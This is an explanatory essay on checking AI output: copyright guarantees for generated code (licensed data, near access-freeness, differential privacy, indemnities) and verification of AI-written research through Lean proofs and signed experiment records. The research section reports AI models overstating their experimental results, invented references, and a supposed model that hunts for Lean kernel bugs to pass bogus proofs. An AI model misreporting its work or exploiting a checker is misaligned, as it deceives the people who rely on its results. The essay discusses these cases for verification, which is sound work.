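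### What Fairly Trained checks

Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all of a model's training data must fall into one of four categories:

- data that someone with the necessary rights supplied for training, under a contract
- data under an open licence that suits the use
- data in the public domain worldwide
- data that the developer fully owns

Any other model the developer uses, including one that generates synthetic training data, must meet the same requirements. (Separately from rights, generated data can also pass on hidden traits of the model that generated it.) The developer must have robust processes for checking whether its suppliers hold the rights they offer and for recording which data went into each training run.

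The developer describes all this in a written submission and pays a fee. Fairly Trained reviews the answers, may ask for more information, and reconsiders the certificate every year. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex said that much of the process was "trust-based" and that Fairly Trained did not inspect a company's systems. He thought this was adequate for now because companies that train without licences are open about it. That is a reasonable response to the concern that companies might lie, which could also expose them to action under consumer-protection law. It is less reassuring about mistakes, because a developer who has relied on a false licence will give wrong answers in good faith.

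Customers also need to know which part of a product the certificate covers. An image generator, for instance, may combine three models with different training data. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* lets a company certify one of them if it tells users which parts have no certificate.

In March 2024, Fairly Trained certified its first large language model, KL3M, from the company 273 Ventures. The headline of Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* also called the model "free of copyright infringement". Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* did not make that claim. It discussed training data and its owners' consent, but did not mention whether KL3M's outputs might infringe anyone's rights.

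The headline could mean that 273 Ventures infringed no copyright when it trained the model, which a review of written answers can't establish. It could also mean that nothing the model writes will infringe copyright, which a customer would want to know, but none of the certificate's requirements concerns outputs. The lack of a certificate doesn't show infringement either, because Fairly Trained refuses to certify any model that relies on fair use, even though a court might find that its training was lawful.

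### How a licensed model can still produce a copy

The copied material may come from the user. If the contributor pasted a competitor's login function into M and asked for a tidier version, the result could closely resemble the original, whatever M's training data contained.

Protected text may also enter the training data under the wrong licence. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe "license laundering", in which somebody republishes a protected work under a licence they had no right to give. When building their eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, they left out several well-known datasets because they could not trust the licence information, and they checked the 1,000 largest websites in their web data by hand. They still warn that some unlicensed material may have got through. For example, a US government publication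 is normally in the public domain, but it may quote a book that is not.

Kandpal and colleagues describe KL3M's training data as almost exclusively government documents, so quotations of this kind could affect the certified model too. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes a formal protocol for deciding which data to include, but establishing a document's copyright status is much easier than establishing the status of every passage it quotes.

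Developers who reuse other people's datasets often have little licence documentation to check. In an audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 96.5% of datasets with a permissive label (one that allows nearly any use) lacked the licence text. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to an application, most of them through a model, and found that 62.3% passed through at least one item with no declared licence. A statement about "licensed data" may therefore rest on a label that nobody can trace back to the owner, although a missing licence doesn't prove that anyone's use was unlawful.

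Finally, a genuine licence to train on a work doesn't necessarily permit copying the work in an output. A publisher may let a developer train on its books without letting the developer's customers republish them. Many open-source licences allow anyone to copy the code if the copy includes the author's name and the licence. If M reproduced a function without that notice, the project would be breaking the licence, even though the developer was entitled to train on the function. According to Kandpal and colleagues, researchers are still working out how to trace a model's output to the training texts that influenced it, so M's provider can't reliably supply the missing notices.

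Licensed training still lowers the risk, because a model can't memorize a text that was never in its data. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) gave two models the opening line of *The Fellowship of the Ring*. The model trained on both protected and unprotected text continued the novel word for word. The model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text wrote something clumsier and more repetitive, but did not copy. US law also allows people to create similar works independently, so code that resembles an existing piece would not infringe it if neither the contributor nor M's training data had any connection to that piece.

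The data statement is therefore evidence about the login change, but it doesn't rule out copying. Researchers have looked for a property of training that would mathematically limit the chance of copying.

### Near access-freeness

To prove infringement in the US, an owner has to show that the accused person had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used these two ideas to define near access-freeness, or NAF. For each protected work *C*, they imagine a "safe" model whose training data did not include *C*. The real model, *p*, is *k*-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

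*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* · safe(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that the real model answers prompt *x* with *y*, and safe(*y* | *x*) is the same chance for the safe model. Summing over all outputs substantially similar to *C* gives the same limit on the chance of copying it. Suppose *k* = 10 and the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such an output. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the real model's chance is at most about one in a million for that prompt.

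If the prompt contains the whole of *C* and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so the limit does not prevent the copying. Vyas and colleagues think this is the right result. They compare it to pasting a protected text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy.

They also showed how to build such a model. A developer splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, then trains a separate model on each half. To answer a prompt, the combined system gives every possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to one. If one model has memorized a novel, the other should almost never write it, so the lower probability will be tiny.

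He et al. developed a method that uses a model trained on licensed data to reduce copying by an existing model. They trained a small model, TinyComma 1.8B, on openly licensed text and used it as the safe model. As the much larger Llama 3.1 70B generated each token, their software limited how far its probabilities could depart from TinyComma's. They tested this and five other pairs of models on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. The method removed up to 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the large model and the safe one, and made Llama about 1.1 times slower. Instructing the model not to output copyrighted material had hardly any effect.

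The measured reduction is more impressive than the mathematical guarantee. The main version from He and colleagues limits the average departure from the safe model, which is weaker than limiting every output. Another version does limit every output, but the allowed departure adds up with each token. At 0.1 per token, the smallest setting they tried, the allowance for a 200-token passage is 20, which permits copying at least a million times as often as the safe model would. This may still be a meaningful limit for a long passage, since the safe model is very unlikely to write the same 200 tokens, but not for a short one.

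### Copying from a near access-free model

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can be near access-free and still let people copy its training data word for word.

One proof uses a prompt that depends on the work without containing any of its text. Copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas but not the ideas, so anyone may type in a summary of a novel. Cohen imagines a training method that stores each work in a table under a description of its ideas. Suppose a developer uses this method to train both models in Vyas and colleagues' system, and only the first model's half of the data contains the novel. Given the summary, the first model always returns the novel, so every other text has a probability of zero. The second model has no entry for the novel and gives it a one-in-a-billion chance. The system takes the lower of the two probabilities for each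 text, which is one in a billion for the novel and zero for everything else. It then scales these up to add to one, so it is certain to output the novel.

This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because in their system *k* can vary with the prompt. Here *k* is about 30, and 2^30 times one in a billion is about one, so the theorem allows the model to copy every time.

Cohen's other proof shows that a fixed *k* doesn't solve the problem, because a user can send many prompts. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with ten random bits (ones and zeros), and the real model answers the prompt "1" with the first ten bits of its training data, "2" with the next ten, and so on. The safe model has a 1-in-1,024 chance of giving the same ten bits, so the real model satisfies the definition with *k* = 10. But a user can recover a text of 1,000 characters, which is about 8,000 bits long,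 with 800 prompts. With a smaller *k*, the user needs more prompts but can still recover the text.

Nobody would build either model for sale, and Cohen accepts that NAF may be useful in many ordinary situations, but the proofs show that the definition alone can't support a promise to users. Cohen also reviews some experimental evidence of a weakness, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators using a variant of one of Vyas and colleagues' methods. When they used a protected image's original caption as the prompt, a single attempt copied the image 0.40% of the time. Making many attempts and keeping the closest match raised this to 13.64%. Their variant differs enough from the original method that the theorem may not apply to it, and an attacker has to know the image to pick the closest match. Still, 0.40% is a high rate for a single attempt with a prompt of a few words.

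### The clean-room definition

Engineers who want to make a compatible version of a competitor's product sometimes work in a "clean room", where they have a description of what the product does but no access to it. If their version resembles the original, they can show that they didn't copy it. Cohen's definition is based on how a user would have fared in a similar situation.

A user is β-blameless if, for every protected work *c*, a model retrained without *c* and everything derived from it would give that user at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to *c* or to any protected work outside the training data. A training method gives clean-room protection, with limits κ and β, if every β-blameless user of the real model has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work.

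The definition applies to what the user finally produces, after any number of prompts and edits, which closes the gap that let a user recover a text ten bits at a time. It also covers a user who knows a work's ideas or owns a copy. It doesn't protect someone who pastes in a novel and asks for it back, because that person would have copied it in the clean room too.

### Differential privacy and later processing

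Cohen then shows that developers can meet this definition with differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any one item in a dataset can affect a result. In training, a developer typically caps the influence of each example on each update to the model and adds random noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra item. Training is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

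P(Train(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(Train(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

Lower values give more protection. If ε = 0 and δ = 0, the item makes no difference, so the model can't learn anything from it.

The guarantee still holds after any later processing. Suppose a user prompts the model for an hour, edits the answers and publishes the result. For any set of possible results, the models that training could have produced and that would lead to a result in that set form a set *S*, so the definition already limits their probability. If the user makes some random choices, the same argument works for each way those choices could turn out, and therefore on average.

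The guarantee holds only if the later steps do not depend on whether the item was in the training data. The user can own the book, because they would own it either way, but a search tool that looks up passages in the training data would break the guarantee.

Differential privacy is unusual among assurances about models because its protection extends to everything people make with the model, even after heavy editing. But it only limits how much one item in the training data could have changed the probabilities of the model's outputs. Cohen needs an assumption about the data to draw a conclusion about copyright.

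### When the dataset is "golden"

Cohen calls a dataset golden if at most one item in it derives from any given protected work. Such a dataset could contain the cover of the Beatles album *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright.

A dataset can be fully licensed without being golden. For example, if it contains fifty licensed parodies of the same cover, the features they share appear fifty times. Differential privacy limits the influence of each parody separately, so the model could still learn those shared features and reproduce the original cover. Cohen notes that even licensed derivative works can lead to unlicensed copying.

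In a golden dataset, removing everything derived from a work means removing at most one item, which is exactly the change that differential privacy covers. A β-blameless user's chance of copying that work is therefore at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding up the chances for all *N* protected works in the data, plus β for works outside it, gives the overall limit:

κ = (e^ε · *N* + 1)β + *N*δ

The number of works matters a great deal. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about one in a million or one in a billion. Ignoring δ, the formula then gives:

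| Protected works in the data | ε | Limit on copying if β is one in a billion | Limit on copying if β is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | About 1 in 6,800 | About 15% |
| 200,000 | 5 | About 3% | None |
| 1 billion | 2 | None | None |

"None" means that the formula gives more than 100%. Cohen's example is too optimistic. It considers someone writing a wedding toast who would accept a 10% risk of copying. For 200,000 works and ε = 5, the paper suggests that this person needs a β of about one in a million, but the formula requires about three in a billion.

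Adding up the chances for every work is very cautious, however. Cohen notes that a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble Dr. Seuss's Cat in the Hat. If only works with similar ideas counted, *N* would be much smaller and the limit more useful, but nobody has yet proved a general result of this kind.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on 13 trillion tokens, mostly in English. The model's privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, so the presence of one protected item can raise the probability of any result to at most about 7.4 times what it would be without that item, plus about one in nine billion.

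The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents or works. A long novel would fill more than a hundred sequences. Google's engineers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate item. If a sequence appears five times, the factor of 7.4 is raised to the fifth power, so the limit rises to about 22,000. The blog post *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) explains that the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many.

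To test for memorization, the team took about a million samples from the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they counted near-copies. Diwan, Wang and Alabi got a different result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, where they tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google had trained without differential privacy. With five attempts, the rates rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

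The two tests are compatible because VaultGemma's guarantee is much weaker for repeated text. This matters for the login change because programmers copy popular snippets of code from project to project, so the guarantee gives the least protection to the code a model is most likely to reproduce.

Cohen's theorem doesn't give VaultGemma's users a useful limit either. It assumes that each item is a whole work and that the dataset is golden, but a huge collection of web text with repeated documents is not golden. Even if it were, *N*δ alone would be 0.11 with a billion protected works in the data, so the formula's limit on the risk could not be below 11%, however careful the user was.

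The guarantee also made Google's model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size without the guarantee, scored 39.75. Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

### Legal and practical objections

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that copyright can't be "reduced to privacy". In their view, methods like NAF and differential privacy are too strict because they limit the use of ideas, facts and public-domain works that anyone may copy, and make no allowance for fair use. They also find these methods too lenient when a protected passage appears in many places. Cohen agrees with all of this but thinks it misses the aim, which is to find conditions sufficient to prevent copying, not to replace copyright law. If a condition is too strict,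 developers lose some useful data and researchers can try to improve it. Cohen requires a golden dataset because a condition that is too lenient doesn't protect anyone.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that NAF rests on a misunderstanding of the law. Someone who has copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would probably have produced it anyway. Cohen accepts this too. If a model's output closely matches a protected text in its training data, the user had access to that text through the model, and a theorem about probabilities doesn't change that. Any protection has to come from making such outputs rare.

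Even a blameless user may be liable for an infringing output, because US courts generally don't require the copyright owner to prove that the user intended to copy. Cohen argues that this may be unjust when people have no practical way to tell whether a model's output infringes, but does not claim that current law exempts them.

The practical objections are harder to answer. Making a dataset golden requires working out which items derive from the same protected work, and that can depend on legal judgments and on works outside the dataset. Cohen considers this hopeless for the enormous datasets developers use to train a model from scratch, but feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items. A developer could use a dataset of that size to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Data suppliers could also record which items share a source.

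However, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning protects only the new data, and the model may already have memorized text from its original training. They call the result a "false sense of security". Cohen's proposal would work only if the existing model had protection of its own or had been trained on licensed data that its developer had checked carefully.

Nobody can check whether a user is β-blameless either, not even the user. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, except that writers and artists seem to do it every day. The theorem is therefore most convincing as an account of what a guarantee would require, and it gives the maintainer no way to check whether the contributor was careful.

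The maintainer can instead search public code for passages that match the forty lines. The search could find a close copy, but it would miss private code, and the maintainer would still have to judge whether a partial match was similar enough to infringe.

### Who pays if the output is a copy

Since customers can't easily check for themselves, many AI companies offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone sues over the model's output. These promises have conditions. Cohen quotes OpenAI's terms as of June 2025, which excluded cases where the customer had changed the output, had combined it with products from elsewhere, or had no right to use the input.

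If M's developer used the same terms, they might easily not cover the login change. The contributor may have edited M's code, and the maintainer will combine it with the rest of the project and may not be a customer. Cohen points out that deciding whether an indemnity applies could mean reconstructing how someone made the output, including the prompts and any other tools they used. The available records would rarely be good enough for that.

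Cohen proposes a simpler rule, under which the model's provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Each side's experts could examine the data, and nobody would have to reconstruct what the user did. The provider could spend less on cleaning its data and accept a greater risk of paying claims, or pass the cost to a supplier that had promised golden data. But the rule depends on differential privacy and golden data, so it has the same practical problems as the theorem.

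A company can sensibly offer an indemnity even if it knows that some outputs will be copies. If one output in a million leads to a claim, and each claim costs $100,000, the indemnity costs the company an average of ten cents per output, which it can add to the price. The indemnity may be worth more to a customer than a certificate, because it pays for lawyers and damages. But it only determines who bears the cost, and the company can offer it without examining the login code. If the forty lines turn out to be a copy, the project may still have to remove them.

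## Research papers and proofs written by AI

The maintainer needs several different checks for forty lines of code, and each can miss something. A research result may be much easier to check than that code, even if it was far harder to find. It may also be much harder, for example when a paper reports experiments that only its authors saw.

### Results that anyone can check directly

An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and RSA encryption relies on how hard it is to recover them. Multiplying 59 by 61 to get 3,599 is easy, but someone who has only 3,599 must search for the factors. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor the 270-digit RSA-896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). A laptop can multiply the two factors and check the product against RSA-896 in a fraction of a second,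 and another quick test confirms that both factors are prime.

Neither test uses any information about Claude. The factors would multiply to the same number even if Claude had guessed them or had a long record of deceiving its users.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes a little more work to check. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches the space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. According to the conjecture, such a map also sends distant points to different places and can be reversed by another polynomial map.

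On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample found with the model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*u*, *v*, *w*), where

*u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

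The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check this by hand. For example, at (1, −3/2, 13/2), *w* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant by hand takes longer, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* provides a few lines of code that verify the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

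The map was hard to find because more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel. Tao puts the number at 1,299, although the formula in the post gives 1,329. The slip doesn't affect the counterexample, because nobody has to rely on Tao or Claude to know that it is correct.

Most important results can't be settled by a single example. One counterexample can disprove a conjecture about all maps, but a claim that an algorithm works on every possible input needs a proof because it covers infinitely many cases.

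### What Lean's kernel checks

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which many results in theoretical computer science had relied on. ETH is about 3-SAT, a type of puzzle with *n* on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes up to 2^*n* attempts. According to ETH, there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles.

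Both companies' papers describe a method that takes

2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, where O allows for a constant factor. The exponent divided by *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, which contradicts ETH.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) explains that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The hosting site, Hexagon, labels the text "primarily AI-generated" and lists human understanding as "some parts". Readers can still rely on the theorem because each company's model also produced a proof in Lean.

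Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as a value of that type. For example, a proof of "if a number is even, its square is even" works like a function. Given a proof that 6 is even, it returns a proof that 36 is even. Lean reports an error if the function is given a proof that 7 is odd, because the types don't match. A long proof combines many steps like this.

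A relatively small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Other software, including AI models, can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel checks the result. MIT lecture notes call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search". CompCert's method for sharing registers works the same way, using a proved checker to check the results of an unproved search.

A model's safety record has no bearing on whether its proof establishes a theorem. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, which covers code that may try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. Such a proof can still establish its theorem, and the manual recommends checking it with a tool called Comparator. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, Comparator takes one file with the statement to prove, another with the proof, and a list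 of permitted assumptions. If readers supply the statement and the list themselves, the proof's author can't substitute an easier theorem unnoticed.

The model's behavior does matter to whoever runs the check, because Lean files are programs and can do more than prove theorems. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is a mathematician's account of looking at Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The mathematician ran the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, in case the code deleted files.

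### Does the formal statement match the paper?

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the Lean file, but not that this statement matches the one in the paper.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena Project shows a Lean version that looks right but refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. People usually notice this sort of mistake because they can't complete the proof.

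A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* illustrate this with the fact that every prime above 2 is odd. A faulty version covers only primes equal to 4. No such primes exist, so the theorem is true but empty, and Lean accepts a very short proof of it.

Mismatches in published work are usually less obvious. Of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. According to Xena Project, OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper sets out a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who knew only that the paper came with a Lean proof might think Lean had checked the conjecture itself.

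Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website whose review of 26 of its own Lean files found similar problems. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

OpenAI's Lean theorem in the ETH case also doesn't match the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the theorem gives a slightly slower running time, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. The exponent divided by *n* still shrinks toward zero, so the Lean theorem refutes ETH. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for this weaker bound. Anyone who needs the faster running time has to rely on OpenAI's written proof.

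Both Lean proofs also count steps on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers use one closer to an ordinary computer. This difference doesn't affect whether the result refutes ETH. The standard models can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so switching models at worst raises the running time to a fixed power. That multiplies the exponent by a constant, so the exponent divided by *n* still shrinks toward zero. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, has since used Claude agents and Lean to check most of the connection between the models.

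Anthropic acknowledged that AI models, "not a mechanical check", had compared its Lean proof with its paper. Readers don't have to trust the models' judgment, because Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short enough for people to read.

Other statements are too long to check this way. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

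### Axioms and bugs in the checker

A Lean proof can use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone could declare "ETH is false" as an axiom and then prove the refutation in one line. The kernel would accept this, but Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the added axiom would appear in that list.

Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. One lets a proof pick an item from any nonempty collection, and the other two let it treat equivalent statements or equivalent objects as equal.

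*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents a thorough check of the proof of this famous conjecture about prime numbers. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the files from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered the library's definitions.

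The axioms a theorem depends on can change between versions of Lean even if its written proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem that uses two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0, because the proof relies on different parts of Lean's own library in the newer version. The theorem still means the same thing, but anyone who reports its axioms also needs to give the Lean version.

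The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, it accepted a file containing a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that a person had produced the file with AI help and that it exploited a missing check. The file also passed nanoda, an independent kernel, because the version in use was a week old and had a different bug. De Moura and his colleagues fixed the official kernel within an hour of the report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear as checked. That bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

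A model's honesty matters slightly more if the kernel may have bugs, because a model looking for bugs to exploit is more likely to find one than an honest model is to hit one by accident. But a better checker can fix this without any change to the model. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that it is consistent, and the official kernel checked that proof.

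The Riemann proof uses Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions that Trail of Bits found to be affected. Sutherland was therefore right to check the proof with nanoda and con-leche as well, and both accepted it.

### A correct theorem with a faulty written proof

Even if the formal statement matches the one in the paper exactly, the paper's proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was sound, but the written proof was still wrong.

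Bastounis and colleagues also examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. At one step, OpenAI's paper bounds *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs *m* + 5, and its proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's step is wrong, and the main theorem holds either way. But a mathematician who reuses the step can't cite the Lean proof as support for the paper's version.

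Papers written by people also contain errors. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Jeremy Tan (2026) translated the main results of a human-written paper into Lean without AI assistance. He found many errors and omissions in the written proof and corrected them in his version.

### What a theorem means in practice

Claims about a theorem's consequences may go well beyond what anyone has proved. For example, the refutation of ETH doesn't show that hard puzzles are easy. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main result tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and conditions. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm won't speed up solving any real puzzle.

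The consequences for theory are much larger. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Their conclusions could still be true, but they need new proofs. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation appeared within about a month, which should make the result easier to understand.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from an internal Claude model and proofs in Lean. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. This means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

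The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use structured lattices, so people needed to know whether the algorithm broke them. Lean had checked the theorem, but experts still had to work out whether it covers the particular problems behind the standards, and how much computation an attack would take at the key sizes in use.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded that the result does not break either standard. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organizations to keep moving to cryptography that resists quantum computers. The panel may need to revise its assessment if somebody finds a faster attack, even though the theorem won't change.

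### Papers that report experiments

A Lean file contains all the evidence for its theorem, whereas an empirical paper only describes the experiments that support its claims. A model can write that description without having run the experiments, or describe real experiments too favorably.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a method for training AI. It compared their results with those of a recent method that people had developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

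Epoch AI had a human result to compare with, but papers on new questions often have none. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by choosing two questions from unpublished human research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The study shows that agents can complete the technical work without producing a result that experts accept, though two questions are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

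Most reviewers know much less about a submission than its authors do. Keita and Homan (2026) illustrate the problem in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* by showing readers two invented tables of test scores and inviting them to pick the one from a real experiment.

Asking for the code helps only partly, because working code shows that an experiment can run but not that the code produced the numbers in the paper. Many papers also lack working code. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at major security conferences, which found that only about 18% came with code that ran.

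### What a signed record would add

Keita and Homan want conferences to require signed records of experiments, and they built a tool called K-Veritas to create them:

1. The author starts the experiment through K-Veritas, which doesn't change the program.
2. K-Veritas records what the program prints and how hard the computer works, and takes hashes of the code.
3. When the program finishes, K-Veritas computes one hash of the whole record and sends it to a separate service.
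4. The service signs the hash with a key that the author never has.

Anyone can then check that the record is unaltered, and the service never sees the data. Keita and Homan express the guarantee as

P(a record passes the check but differs from what K-Veritas observed) ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here ε_sig is the chance of forging the signature and ε_hash is the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero.

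However, K-Veritas may not have observed what the reader wants to know. It takes the results from whatever the program prints, so a one-line program that prints "accuracy 94.7%" could get a valid record for that number. Someone who read the code would notice, and the lack of computing activity might also be a clue, but some real experiments are nearly as short. One public record covers an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds and, according to its report, involved too little activity to judge.

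The protection therefore varies with what the author does:

| What the author does | Would the signed record reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Changes a number in the paper after the experiment | Yes, because the paper and the record no longer match |
| Edits the log | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| Runs the experiment many times and reports the best result | Yes, if every run went through K-Veritas |
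| Writes a program that prints invented results | Perhaps, from the code or the lack of computing activity |
| Alters the operating system so that it reports false activity | No |
| Runs a badly designed experiment | No |

K-Veritas can also log an AI agent's actions of chosen types, such as writing a file, before they take effect. Each log entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can later remove a failed experiment without breaking the chain. This would be useful for AI-written papers, where the person submitting the work may not have watched the experiments.

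A signed record would not correct a misleading description. A write-up could give every number correctly and still present 2% of the human method's gain as a breakthrough. Reviewers would have to compare the paper's conclusions with the recorded results and judge whether the experiment was a fair test.

### Invented references

AI-written papers sometimes cite work that doesn't exist. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 papers that had passed peer review and been accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS for 2025. In January 2026, it reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the papers, or about 1% of them.

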